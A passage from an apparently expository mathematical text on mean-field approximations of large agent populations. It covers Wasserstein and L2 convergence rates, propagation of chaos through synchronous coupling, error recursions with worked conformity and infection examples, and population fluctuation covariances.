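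In dimension two, each level adds about 1/√N to the bound, and there are about ½ log₂ N levels, or ten for a million agents. The total is of order (log N)/√N, which is slightly too large. Bobkov and Ledoux obtain the correct order by writing the difference between the distributions as a sum of waves and adding the squares of their contributions. The expected square of a wave's coefficient is at most 4/N, and a wave of frequency m has weight 1/|m|². In the plane, these weights add up to about log N before the waves become too fine to matter. The sum of squares is therefore of order (log N)/N, and its square root is the order given in the table.

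Bobkov and Ledoux's bound has the better order, but this is no help in practice with the constants they give. In dimension two, their explicit bound is 10√((1 + log N)/N), or 0.32 for N = 10,000. Fournier's bound has the worse factor log N, but after conversion to the same Euclidean distance it is smaller until N reaches about 10^40. Bobkov and Ledoux's argument has another advantage for mean-field models, because it lets different agents draw from different distributions, as they do in one step of a population, and requires the draws to be only pairwise independent.

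How much of the error comes from randomness also depends on the dimension. On a line or circle, a planner who places N agents freely can bring W₁ down to order 1/N. In dimension three or higher, careful placement approximates a smooth distribution better than independent draws do by at most a constant factor. *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control* (Munoz, 2026) studies a planner who steers agents while individual noise keeps scattering them. In dimension one, the planner's optimal cost for N agents differs from the limit cost by at most order N^(−4/7), up to a logarithmic factor, and no faster power-law rate holds for every problem in the class. Coordination therefore does better than independent draws in dimension one, but worse than free placement, because keeping the agents evenly spread takes effort.

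For a particular distribution, W₁ can shrink faster than the table indicates. If μ puts half of its mass on each of two points, W₁ is the distance between the points times the error in the share of agents at one of them, so it is of order 1/√N in every dimension. More generally, Fournier cites work in which the rate depends on the dimension of the set that carries μ. If agents have six coordinates but all lie on a smooth curve, the rate is the one for dimension one.

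Unbounded states can slow convergence further. Fournier and Guillin's bound has an extra term of order N^(−(q−1)/q) when the mean of |x|^q is finite. With q = 1.5, the guaranteed rate is only N^(−1/3), even on a line, because rare agents very far away contribute too much to the transport distance.

### One fixed average

Often the agents respond to a few averages, such as the mean position or the share of agents in some region, rather than to every detail of the distribution. Let f be a fixed function of the state with values between −1 and 1. Its average over N independent agents,

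(f(X_1) + f(X_2) + … + f(X_N))/N,

has a variance of at most 1/N. The calculation is the one for a single share, and the dimension of the state never enters it. For 10,000 agents in a six-dimensional unit cube, the mean of any one coordinate has an RMS error of at most 0.005, although Fournier's bound on W₁ is 0.42.

The two figures are compatible because W₁ is the largest difference over functions u that can be chosen after the agents have drawn their positions. Take u(x) to be the distance from x to the nearest agent, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Its average over the N agents is zero, since every agent is at distance zero from itself, but its average over a uniform μ is of order N^(−1/d). This u depends on where the gaps between agents fall, so it could not have been chosen before the draw.

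The error can also be bounded for many functions at once, provided that the class of functions is not too rich. *A class of dimension-free metrics for the convergence of empirical measures* (Han, Hu and Long, 2021) gives a condition that uses an independent random sign for each agent. If the best correlation between the signs and the values of any function in the class is only of order 1/√N on average, and the functions share a Lipschitz bound, then the expected squared error of the worst function is at most C/N in every dimension. Suitable classes include certain two-layer neural networks with limits on the size of their weights. The constant C can depend on the dimension, because it contains the mean squared length of the state vector, which is d/3 for a uniform distribution on the cube [0, 1]^d.

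## What convergence in L2 means

Let φ be a function that assigns a number to each state, such as a reward, or 1 for an infected computer and 0 for any other. Its average under a distribution μ is

⟨μ, φ⟩ = Σ_s μ(s) φ(s),

with an integral in place of the sum if the states are continuous. Then ⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ is the average over the N agents at time t, and ⟨μ_t, φ⟩ is the limit model's prediction of it. The population average converges to the prediction in L2, or in mean square, if

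E[|⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ − ⟨μ_t, φ⟩|²] → 0 as N → ∞.

The expected value averages over all the noise up to time t, with t and φ fixed. The definition doesn't specify a rate of convergence. The usual rate of 1/√N for the RMS error means the expected squared error is at most C/N, where the constant C may depend on t and φ.

### Variance and bias

The squared error again splits into scatter and bias:

E[|⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ − ⟨μ_t, φ⟩|²] = Var(⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩) + (E[⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩] − ⟨μ_t, φ⟩)².

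Both terms must vanish. If the agents are exchangeable, the variance involves only two of them:

Var(⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩) = (1/N) Var(φ(X^1_t)) + (1 − 1/N) Cov(φ(X^1_t), φ(X^2_t)).

For bounded φ, the first term shrinks like 1/N whatever the agents do, so the variance tends to zero exactly when the covariance between two agents does. In the earlier example of 100 conformists with a = 0.5 who start from an even split, the first term is 0.0025 at the second step and the second term is 0.0006, so the RMS error is 0.056.

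This links L2 convergence to propagation of chaos, the property that agents who start independent are nearly independent at any fixed later time when N is large. *Coloured Epidemic Models* (2026) states the general theorem that any fixed number of exchangeable agents become independent in the limit, each with distribution μ_t, if and only if μ^N_t converges to the deterministic μ_t. It is enough to check this independence for two agents. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) adds that this classical notion is qualitative, so a convergence rate needs a separate proof.

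The bias is usually much smaller than the scatter. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2018) calculates both quantities when agents have finitely many states and the population map is twice differentiable. Up to smaller terms, the share of agents in each state has variance W/N and bias V/N, where V and W depend on the time but not on N. The squared bias is therefore of order 1/N², which is also why expected returns can converge faster than RMS errors.

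In the infection model without surges, suppose that 200 of 1,000 computers are infected. After one step, the infected share has no bias and a variance of 0.000091. The population map, 1.2y − 0.4y², is curved, so its average over this scatter is 0.4 × 0.000091 lower than its value at the mean share. After two steps, the expected share is therefore 0.000036 below the limit's 0.249, while the share's standard deviation is 0.014. The conformity map is a straight line, so it produces no bias.

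Gast and colleagues add a correction, V/N, to the limit's prediction. In two of their examples, this brings the typical error in expected values below 1% with ten agents. The correction can't remove the random scatter around the expected values, so the RMS error barely changes.

### Chebyshev's inequality

An RMS error also limits how often large errors occur. Let D be the error and ε a positive threshold. Whenever |D| is at least ε, D² is at least ε², so E[D²] is at least ε² times the probability of that event. Dividing by ε² gives Chebyshev's inequality,

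P(|D| ≥ ε) ≤ E[D²]/ε².

For 100 independent fair choices, the mean squared error of the share is 0.0025. The chance that the share misses 1/2 by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 0.0025/0.01 = 0.25. The true value is about 0.035. A designer relying on the inequality would use 500 agents to keep this risk to at most 5%, although 100 are enough. However, the inequality requires only the mean square of D, and it also holds for dependent agents.

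### Other modes of convergence

The population average converges in probability if, for every ε > 0, the probability that it differs from the prediction by more than ε goes to zero as N grows. L2 convergence implies this by Chebyshev's inequality. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, the error goes to zero along the sequence N = 1, 2, 3, …, so it requires a joint model of the populations of all sizes. Convergence in distribution means only that a histogram of outcomes over many runs approaches the histogram of the limit. For convergence of expectations, the mean has to approach the mean of the limit.

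Four small examples separate these modes.

| Example | Expectations | In distribution | In probability | Almost surely | In L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin: one fair toss sends all agents to option 1 or all to option 2; the prediction for the share is 1/2 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Reversed surges: the limit model of the infection receives a surge whenever the real network has none, and the reverse | yes | yes | no | no | no |
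| Breakdown: all agents earn 1/2, but with probability 1/N, independently for each N, all earn nothing; the prediction is 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Jackpot: the average reward is 0, but with probability 1/N² it is N; the prediction is 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

With the shared coin, the share is always off by 1/2. Reversing the surges keeps their probability correct, since surges occur at half of all steps, but one step after a start at 20% the prediction is always off by 6.4 percentage points. The distribution can be right while the predictions are wrong only because the limit is random. If the limit is a fixed number, convergence in distribution implies convergence in probability, meaning that the outcomes concentrate around that number.

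In the breakdown example, the squared error is 1/(4N). The chance that no population from N = 1,001 to N = 2,000 breaks down is the product of the factors 1 − 1/N, which is exactly 1/2. The same is true from 2,001 to 4,000 and for every later doubling, so breakdowns never stop along the sequence. This matters little to someone who runs a single population of 10,000 agents, because that population has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down.

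The expected number of jackpots over all population sizes is about 1.6, so with probability one only finitely many occur. Yet the expected squared error is N²/N² = 1 for every N.

This last failure requires rewards without an upper limit. If the error never exceeds a number B, then for every ε

E[D²] ≤ ε² + B² P(|D| > ε).

Under convergence in probability, the last term goes to 0, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, so does the expected squared error. Convergence in L2 and convergence in probability are therefore equivalent for bounded quantities. The almost sure theorem of Carmona and Laurière thus also gives L2 convergence for every bounded continuous φ, though without a rate. For unbounded rewards, even the expected value can fail to converge to the limit in probability. If the jackpot is N² instead of N, the average reward still converges to 0 in probability, but its expected value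 is 1 for every N.

### Convergence to a random limit

Under common noise, μ_t is random, but the definition of L2 convergence stays the same as long as the prediction uses the same common shocks as the population. Suppose 200 of 1,000 computers are infected and surges occur at half of all steps. Someone who knows whether a surge has occurred predicts an infected share of 28.8% or 22.4%, with an RMS error of 0.011. This error comes only from individual noise, so it shrinks like 1/√N.

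Someone who doesn't know about the surge can at best predict the unconditional mean, 25.6%, with an RMS error of 0.034. The variance splits accordingly,

Var(⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩) = E[Var(⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ | shocks)] + Var(E[⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ | shocks]),

which here is 0.00012 + 0.00102. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. The second is the square of the 3.2 percentage points by which this forecast misses even in an infinite population. The limit model can still give that person the correct odds of the two scenarios, because convergence in distribution is enough for this.

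Jourdain and Tse (2020), in *Central limit theorem over non-linear functionals of empirical measures*, write the population average as its limit plus a fluctuation divided by √N. As N grows, the average converges to a number, but the fluctuation keeps its spread and converges only in distribution.

### Averages, paths, worst moments and densities

Researchers use "L2" for several errors besides that of a population average. For agents who diffuse in continuous time and have Lipschitz interactions, Bolley (2010), in *Optimal coupling for mean field limits*, reviews a bound on the error of one tagged agent:

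E[|X^i_t − X̄^i_t|²] ≤ C/N.

Here X̄^i is a companion process with the same starting state and individual noise as agent i, but it responds to μ_t instead of μ^N_t. The bound means that the representative agent's path is a good approximation of a real agent's path. It also implies a squared error of order 1/N for the population average of any Lipschitz φ. The converse is false, because conformists and agents who repeat their own last pick can have identical population shares but behave differently as individuals.

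With discrete options, the tagged agent's error shrinks more slowly. Suppose 10,000 conformists with a = 0.5 start with independent fair picks. At the next step, each agent and its companion compare the same random number with their own probabilities of picking option 1. These probabilities differ by about 0.002 on average, so about one agent in 500 picks a different option from its companion. With the options coded as 0 and 1, the RMS distance between agent and companion is 0.045 and shrinks like N^(−1/4). The RMS error of the share is only 0.0056.

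A user who can't afford even one large excursion, such as the operator of an electricity grid, needs a bound on the worst moment,

E[max_{t≤T} |⟨μ^N_t, φ⟩ − ⟨μ_t, φ⟩|²].

Over T discrete steps this is at most the sum of the squared errors at the individual steps, so for fixed T it is of order 1/N. But the constant can matter a great deal. If 100 agents toss fair coins at each of 100 steps, the probability that the share of heads misses 1/2 by more than 0.1 is 0.035 at any given step, but 0.97 for at least one of the steps.

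In continuous time, a small mean squared error at each moment does not guarantee a small worst error over an interval. Suppose the breakdown above occurs once an hour, at a random moment, and lasts for 1/N of the hour. The mean squared error at any given moment is about 1/(4N), but the worst error in the hour is always 1/2. *Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization* (2026), which studies particle swarms that search for the minimum of a function, distinguishes control of whole paths from control at separate times. It shows that control of whole paths, which it proves by coupling, implies uniform convergence over the time interval.

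The L2 norm of a density measures something else again. Hess-Childs and Rowan (2023), in *Higher-order propagation of chaos in L² for interacting diffusions*, compare the joint density f_j of j agents with the density ρ_j of j independent representative agents:

D_j = (∫ |f_j/ρ_j − 1|² ρ_j dx)^(1/2).

This formula involves two probability distributions and no random error. For bounded pairwise interactions, D_j is of order j/N. The probability of any event that concerns only these j agents differs by at most D_j/2 between the population and the limit. For two of the 100 conformists at the second step, D_2 equals their correlation, 0.0025, so they pick the same option with probability 0.50125 instead of 0.5.

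A user who cares about a few specific agents therefore gets an accuracy of order 1/N. This accuracy does not extend to the share, which still fluctuates by about 1/√N, or to the joint density of all agents, for which Hess-Childs and Rowan's best bound grows exponentially with N.

### What convergence at fixed times leaves open

Rare events can have very different probabilities even when the RMS error is the same. The breakdown example has the same RMS error, 1/(2√N), as the share of heads in N fair tosses. With N = 10,000, the average drops from 1/2 to zero with probability 1/10,000 in the breakdown example and 10^(−3010) in the coin tosses. Chebyshev's inequality gives the same bound for both, and that bound is exact for the breakdown. A tighter bound requires knowing more about the agents. In the settings that Bolley reviews, the average of a Lipschitz φ misses the prediction by more than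 √(C/N) + r with probability at most 2e^(−cNr²), where neither c nor C depends on N.

Convergence in L2 at each fixed t also doesn't determine long-run behavior, because C may grow with t. In the infection model without surges, the limit share approaches 50% from any positive start. But in a finite network, all infected computers can recover in the same step while no other computer catches the infection. With five of ten computers infected, the chance of this is about 1 in 10,000 per step. Because this can happen from any configuration, the infection eventually dies out permanently in every finite network. The long-run infected share is therefore 50% if we let N grow before t, but zero if we let t grow first.

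Bourguin and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time quantitative fluctuations of large scale interacting particle systems*, exclude such behaviour by assuming that the limit dynamics damp every disturbance exponentially fast. The bias then stays below a fixed multiple of 1/N at all times. The long-run formula of Gast and colleagues similarly requires a single resting point that attracts every starting state, with exponentially fast convergence near that point. In an example where convergence is slower, the long-run error in the expected share is of order 1/√N instead of 1/N.

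Finally, L2 convergence describes an average over runs, but a user may get only one. If 1,001 conformists start with independent fair picks, the limit share is 1/2 at every step. In each run one option is ahead at every step, and by symmetry each option is ahead in half the runs. The RMS error limits the size of the lead, but the limit model can't predict which option is ahead.

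## How errors carry from one step to the next

The one-step calculation compares a population's next distribution with Γ(μ^N_t, π), the prediction from its current distribution μ^N_t, while the limit model predicts from μ_t. After the first step, μ^N_t and μ_t differ. In the second step, the population map enlarges or shrinks this error, and new randomness adds to it. A bound on the error at step t therefore has to account for the errors from all earlier steps.

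### Chaos as independence

In this literature, "chaos" means independence. Baldi and Morandotti (2025), in *Well-posedness and propagation of chaos for multi-agent models with strategies*, trace the idea to Ludwig Boltzmann, who assumed that the particles of a gas behave independently of each other when there are very many. Mark Kac made this assumption into a precise property, called propagation of chaos, and Henry McKean showed that it holds for certain diffusing particles.

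Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions*, defines propagation of chaos for agents that are exchangeable at the start. Suppose any fixed number k of them become independent draws from μ_0 as N grows. Chaos propagates if the same then holds at every later time t, with μ_t in place of μ_0.

### Each agent and its companion

The usual proof pairs each agent with a companion, described above, that has the same starting state and individual noise but responds to μ_t instead of μ^N_t. We draw the starting states independently from μ_0. Since μ_t is fixed in advance, the companions don't influence one another, so they are N independent copies of the representative agent.

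For finitely many states, let g_t be the probability that an agent and its companion are in different states at time t. At the start g_0 = 0. The proof assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz in the following sense. If one agent is in state x and faces the distribution μ, another is in state x′ and faces μ′, and both receive the same noise, then their next states differ with probability at most

K_s · 1{x ≠ x′} + K_μ · ½‖μ − μ′‖₁,

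where 1{x ≠ x′} is 1 if the states differ and 0 otherwise. K_s measures how much an agent's own state matters, and K_μ how much the distribution matters.

This condition concerns an average over the noise. Motte and Pham (2022) point out in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* that with finitely many states, we cannot require it to hold for each fixed value of the noise, because the next state then either stays the same or jumps. In the conformity example, an agent and its companion pick different options only if their shared random number falls between their probabilities of picking option 1. Those probabilities differ by |a| times the error in the share, so K_s = 0 and K_μ = |a|.

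To bound g_{t+1}, we need the distance between μ^N_t and μ_t. The empirical measure of the companions lies between them. It differs from μ^N_t only through agents that have parted from their companions, and half the ℓ1 distance is at most the fraction of such agents, which is g_t on average. It differs from μ_t only by the sampling error of N independent draws, which adds at most ½√(|S|/N) on average. Together,

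g_{t+1} ≤ K_s g_t + K_μ (g_t + ½√(|S|/N)) = (K_s + K_μ) g_t + ½K_μ√(|S|/N).

Starting from g_0 = 0, we apply this inequality t times:

g_t ≤ ½K_μ√(|S|/N) · (1 + (K_s + K_μ) + … + (K_s + K_μ)^(t−1)).

For fixed t, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√N. For any k agents, with probability at least 1 − k·g_t, all of them are in the same states as their companions, which are independent. The probability of any event involving only these agents therefore differs by at most k·g_t from its value for k independent representative agents. This difference vanishes as N grows, which proves propagation of chaos.

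Lacker credits this method, known as synchronous coupling, to Alain-Sol Sznitman's 1991 lectures. *Propagation of chaos* (Chaintron and Diez, 2021) reviews it along with many other methods.

### The error recursion

Someone who cares only about the distribution can leave out the companions. Let e_t be the expected ℓ1 distance between μ^N_t and μ_t. By the triangle inequality, the error at the next step is at most the sum of two distances: from μ^N_{t+1} to Γ(μ^N_t, π), and from there to Γ(μ_t, π) = μ_{t+1}. The one-step calculation bounds the expected value of the former by C/√N, with C = √|S|. The latter is at most L times the present error, by the definition of the Lipschitz constant L. Hence

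e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + C/√N.

If the population starts exactly at μ_0, then e_1 ≤ C/√N, e_2 ≤ (1 + L)C/√N, and in general

e_t ≤ (C/√N)(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) = (C/√N)(L^t − 1)/(L − 1).

When L = 1, the sum is t. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove a version in which the agents draw their starting states at random. The random draw adds one more sampling error, so L^(t+1) replaces L^t. Their C is |S|√(π/2), where π is the number 3.14…, because they bound the error of each state separately. For ten states, C is 12.5, compared with 3.2 for √|S|.

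The table evaluates the bound for a one-step error of 0.01, which corresponds to C = 1 and N = 10,000.

| L | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | grows linearly |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.26 | 1.87 | grows exponentially |

If L is below 1, the map shrinks old errors at each step, and the total never exceeds C/((1 − L)√N). If L = 1, old errors persist, so keeping the same accuracy over twice as many steps takes four times as many agents. If L is above 1, each further step multiplies the required number of agents by about L². With L = 1.2, the bound is almost useless after 20 steps, because two distributions are never more than 2 apart. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which errors do grow exponentially, but the recursion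 often overestimates the error.

The recursion can greatly overstate the error, partly because L describes the worst distribution, which the population may never visit or may soon leave. In the infection model without surges, the map 1.2y − 0.4y² stretches small errors by the factor 1.2 − 0.8y. This factor is largest at y = 0, so L = 1.2, but it falls below 1 once more than a quarter of the computers are infected, and it is 0.8 at the resting point of 50%. For 1,000 computers, 200 of them initially infected, the one-step RMS error is at most 0.016. The recursion then bounds the RMS error in the infected share at 0.33 after nine steps and 2.95 after twenty. A calculation that follows the stretching factor along the path gives about 0.026 after nine steps, which is the peak, and 0.022 after twenty.

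The recursion also overstates the error when agents ignore one another. Γ is then the map of an ordinary Markov chain, which never increases the ℓ1 distance between two distributions but may not decrease it, so L can be 1 and the bound can grow with t. Comparing agents with their companions gives a better bound. With K_μ = 0, each agent always has the same state as its companion, so the only error is the sampling error of N independent draws, which stays below √(|S|/N) at all times.

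### What each premise does

The Lipschitz condition limits how much a small error in the distribution can change an agent's next state, and it has to hold for the policy as well as the environment. Suppose each agent picks option 1 if more than half of the population picked it last time, and option 2 otherwise. In the limit model, everyone picks option 2 after an even split. But if N agents start with independent fair picks, more than half of them pick option 1 in nearly half of all runs, and everyone then picks option 1 in the next step. In those runs, the limit model's share for option 1 is off by 1, however large N is.

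If the response is continuous but not Lipschitz, convergence can be slower. Suppose agents pick option 1 with probability 1/2 + √((x − 1/2)/2) when the share x is above one half, and with a mirror-image probability when it is below. An error of 0.005, typical of 10,000 fair picks, becomes 0.05 after one step and 0.16 after two. The order of the error goes from N^(−1/2) to N^(−1/4) and then N^(−1/8). The error still goes to zero as N grows, for any fixed t.

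Because of such cases, the almost sure convergence theorem of Carmona and Laurière, which assumes only continuity, cannot give a rate. Its continuity condition allows finite state sets because, at a given state and distribution, the next state may jump for a set of individual noise values that has probability zero. In the conformity example, the only such value is the agent's probability of picking option 1. If the rewards are bounded and continuous, the theorem also gives convergence of the expected return under a fixed policy.

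The proof uses the independence of individual noise to treat the companions as N independent draws from μ_t. If all agents used the same coin flips, the companions would too, and their empirical measure would not approach μ_t. The argument still works with common noise if the agents and their companions receive the same common shocks, because the companions are then independent draws from μ_t given those shocks. Motte and Pham therefore impose their Lipschitz condition separately for each value of the common shock.

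The proof uses the premise of identical agents twice, to give all companions the same law μ_t and to equate the average fraction of agents that have parted from their companions with g_t, the probability that a single agent has done so. Small departures from this premise add little error. Yardim and colleagues let each agent follow its own policy and compare the population with a limit model that has one reference policy. This adds the term ½K_a·Δ_t to their recursion, where K_a measures how strongly actions affect transitions and Δ_t is the average ℓ1 distance between the agents' policies and the reference policy. If only one agent deviates, Δ_t is at most 2/N, so the extra term is at most K_a/N, which is much smaller than the sampling error.

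The companions are less useful when a planner may give every agent a different rule and let each rule react to every agent's individual noise, because the limit model has no counterpart for such rules. Motte and Pham therefore compare the Bellman equations of the finite and infinite problems instead of the agents' paths. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (Mekkaoui and Pham, 2026) handles lasting differences between agents by adding a label to each agent's state.

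### The conformity example

For conformists who start from an even split, we can calculate the accumulated error exactly. By symmetry the expected share is always 1/2, so the variance of the share is also its squared error. Given the present share x, each agent picks option 1 with probability p = 1/2 + a(x − 1/2), and the next share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. The variance of the next share is the expected value of this conditional variance plus the variance of p. Since p(1 − p) = 1/4 − a²(x − 1/2)²,

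Var_{t+1} = (1/N)(1/4 − a²·Var_t) + a²·Var_t = 1/(4N) + a²(1 − 1/N)·Var_t.

The term 1/(4N) is the variance of N fair picks. The other term is the part of the old variance that survives the step. It is slightly smaller than a²·Var_t because a population away from an even split has less randomness in its next picks. For |a| < 1, the variance settles at

Var = 1 / (4(N − a²(N − 1))).

The table gives the long-run values for N = 100. Its last column shows how many independent agents would fluctuate as much as the 100 conformists.

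| a | Bound from the error recursion | Exact standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.058 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.112 | 20 |

With a = 0.9, more than half of any lead that option 1 gains by chance remains after six steps, so the share at any moment reflects the chance outcomes of many earlier steps. Changing the sign of a doesn't change the standard deviations, because a appears in the formula only as a². When a is negative, the lead switches from one option to the other at each step, apart from the effect of new noise.

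The recursion bound is far above the exact value for a = 0.9 because it adds errors as if they all had the same sign. Each step's new noise is uncorrelated with the error carried over, so the two partly cancel and their variances add. For large N, the long-run standard deviation is close to 1/(2√N) divided by √(1 − a²), while the recursion bound divides 1/(2√N) by 1 − |a|. Interaction changes the constant but not the 1/√N rate, and for large N the share is also approximately Gaussian.

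### Sharper rates for a few agents

The companion argument gives a loose bound for small groups. Suppose 100 conformists with a = 0.5 start with independent fair picks. After one step, an agent and its companion differ with probability 0.02, so the argument guarantees only that the probability of any event involving two agents is within 0.04 of its value for independent agents. The correlation of 0.0025 calculated earlier limits the error to 0.00125. Agents differ from their companions about equally often in either direction, so these differences barely change the agents' joint distribution.

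Lacker avoids this loss for agents who diffuse in continuous time. He measures the distance from independence by the relative entropy H_k, the average of log(P/Q) under P, where P is the joint density of k agents and Q is the density of k independent representative agents. He proves that if H_k is at most of order (k/N)² at the start, it stays so at every later time. Treating the k agents as independent then changes the probability of any event involving them by at most order k/N. Earlier entropy methods bounded the relative entropy of the whole population by a constant, then bounded each group's entropy by its proportional share. This gives a bound of order k/N on H_k but only √(k/N) on the error in event probabilities, a rate that many researchers believed to be optimal.

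His proof compares groups of k agents with groups of k + 1. The k agents influence one another directly, but each such influence has a weight of only about 1/N. They also feel the remaining agents, and how far that influence departs from the limit depends on the joint distribution of the k agents and one more. This leads to the inequality

dH_k/dt ≤ M·k(k − 1)²/(N − 1)² + γk(H_{k+1} − H_k),

where M and γ are constants that depend on the interaction (γ is not the discount factor here). Lacker applies the inequality repeatedly, moving from k to k + 1 and onwards, until a crude bound on the entropy of all N agents suffices. This gives order k³/N². A second pass uses the near-independence just proved to bring it down to k²/N². A Gaussian example shows that the rate cannot be improved. The method does exclude interactions that become very strong at short distances, except for mild cases.

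Improving the error bound for two agents from order 1/√N to order 1/N also tightens the bound for population averages. The variance of an average depends on the covariance between two agents, and for a bounded function this covariance is at most a constant times the largest error in their event probabilities. An error of order 1/N for two agents therefore gives a mean squared error of order 1/N for the average, or an RMS error of order 1/√N. With the older bound, the same argument would give an RMS error bound of order N^(−1/4).

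Lacker's original bound holds over a finite time. *Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos* (2022) extends the sharp rate to all times when μ_t also satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality whose constant does not worsen over time. This result covers, for example, certain particles that a potential pulls back when they stray far away.

### Strategies and whole trajectories as states

Recent work applies these arguments to agents with richer states. Baldi and Morandotti use synchronous coupling in continuous time for agents whose state consists of a position and a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the pure strategies are "leader" and "follower", the mixed strategy is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the agent's degree of leadership. Positions drift and receive individual noise. Strategies change by a deterministic rule, and both depend on the joint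 distribution of positions and strategies in the population. For Lipschitz rules, the coupling gives

E[max_{t≤T} |Y^i_t − Ȳ^i_t|²] ≤ C_T · E[W₂(Σ̄^N, Σ)²],

where Y^i is the state of agent i and Ȳ^i that of its companion. Σ is the law of a companion's whole path, Σ̄^N is the empirical measure of N such paths, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances.

The right-hand side goes to zero as N grows, which proves convergence in L2 at the worst moment up to time T. Baldi and Morandotti don't say how fast it goes to zero, and a good general rate is unlikely because Wasserstein rates get worse as dimension increases and paths form an infinite-dimensional space. The constant C_T comes from Grönwall's inequality, the continuous-time counterpart of applying the recursion t times, and it grows at least exponentially with T. If T and the model's three Lipschitz constants all equal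 1, the formula for C_T gives about 2 × 10^59. The theorem justifies the limit model but doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many agents are enough.

Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, treat an agent's entire trajectory of H steps as one state. Their planner learns offline, from recorded episodes and without further interaction with the environment. It generates trajectories with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise gradually until a plausible trajectory remains. The trajectories of different agents interact while this happens. For M of the N trajectories, Li and colleagues bound the relative entropy by

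e^(c₀) · (C₁ + C₂·H·L_eff²) · M/N,

where L_eff measures how strongly the denoising can stretch differences between trajectories. This is the older order M/N, without Lacker's square, but it is small for groups of about √N trajectories. The planner therefore begins with about √N trajectories and branches out to all N during the denoising.

Li and colleagues bound the loss in return caused by the mean-field approximation by a term of order H²·L_eff/√N. The error recursion also gives a factor of H² when L = 1, because the errors tC/√N add up to about H²C/(2√N) over H steps. However, Li and colleagues have to assume that L_eff·H is at most c₀ to rule out exponential growth. They measured values of L_eff·H up to 2.3 on their three benchmarks, and the error grew like a power of H with an exponent between 1.86 and 2.11.

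It is unclear from that evidence what happens over much longer horizons. Suppose L_eff·H already equals c₀ = 2.3 and H doubles. If L_eff halves, c₀ can stay the same and the bound on the loss only doubles. If L_eff stays the same, c₀ must double, and the factor e^(c₀), which also multiplies this bound, rises from about 10 to about 100.

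## The central limit theorem for a population

An RMS error measures the typical size of a fluctuation but does not determine how often much larger ones occur. If the population map is smooth and the population is large, the fluctuation at a fixed time is approximately Gaussian. One can calculate its covariance from the limit model without simulating any agents.

### Magnifying the error by √N

Suppose each of N agents chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin. The share choosing option 1 then has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). The table shows the standard deviation after we multiply the difference between the share and 1/2 by different powers of N.

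| N | times N^(1/4) | times √N | times N^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 16 |

Multiplying the error by a smaller power of N than √N makes it vanish as N grows, and multiplying by a larger power makes it diverge. With √N, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the histogram of outcomes approaches a Gaussian curve. The match is already close for 100 agents. The share misses 1/2 by more than 0.1 with probability 0.0352, and the Gaussian curve gives 0.0357 if we place the boundary halfway between 60 and 61 agents.

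For a population that changes over time, the fluctuation process is

G^N_t = √N(μ^N_t − μ_t).

With finitely many states, G^N_t is a vector with one entry per state. An entry is positive when its state holds more agents than the limit predicts. The entries sum to zero because a surplus in one state must be balanced by deficits in others.

### Linearising the population map

Fix the policy and leave out common noise. The next distribution is the population map's prediction plus the sampling error of one step, which we write as ξ^N_{t+1}/√N:

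μ^N_{t+1} = Γ(μ^N_t, π) + ξ^N_{t+1}/√N.

Since μ^N_t is close to μ_t, we can replace Γ near μ_t by its linear approximation,

Γ(μ^N_t, π) ≈ μ_{t+1} + J_t(μ^N_t − μ_t),

where J_t is the matrix of partial derivatives of Γ at μ_t. If Γ has two derivatives, the neglected remainder is of order 1/N, so it vanishes even after multiplication by √N. Subtracting μ_{t+1} and multiplying by √N gives

G^N_{t+1} ≈ J_t G^N_t + ξ^N_{t+1}.

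The new noise has mean zero whatever the present configuration, so it is uncorrelated with G^N_t. The covariance matrix Σ_t of the fluctuation therefore satisfies, in the limit,

Σ_{t+1} = J_t Σ_t J_tᵀ + C_t.

J_t describes how a deviation passes from one step to the next. Let P_t(y | x) be the probability of moving from state x to state y under the policy when the distribution is μ_t. Then

J_t(y, x) = P_t(y | x) + Σ_z μ_t(z) ∂P_t(y | z)/∂μ(x).

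The first term of J_t follows the surplus agents themselves, and the second is their effect on everyone else. In the infection model without surges, suppose 20% of computers are infected and one more becomes infected. Its chance of being infected at the next step rises from 0.08 to 0.8, which adds 0.72 infected computers on average. It also infects 0.32 others on average. The total, 1.04, is the slope of the population map at that point. If the policy reacts to the distribution, the second term includes that reaction.

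C_t is the covariance of the fresh sampling noise:

C_t(y, y) = Σ_x μ_t(x) P_t(y | x)(1 − P_t(y | x)),

C_t(y, z) = −Σ_x μ_t(x) P_t(y | x) P_t(z | x) for y ≠ z.

The diagonal entries are N times the one-step variances calculated earlier. The other entries are negative or zero because an agent that arrives in y can't also arrive in z.

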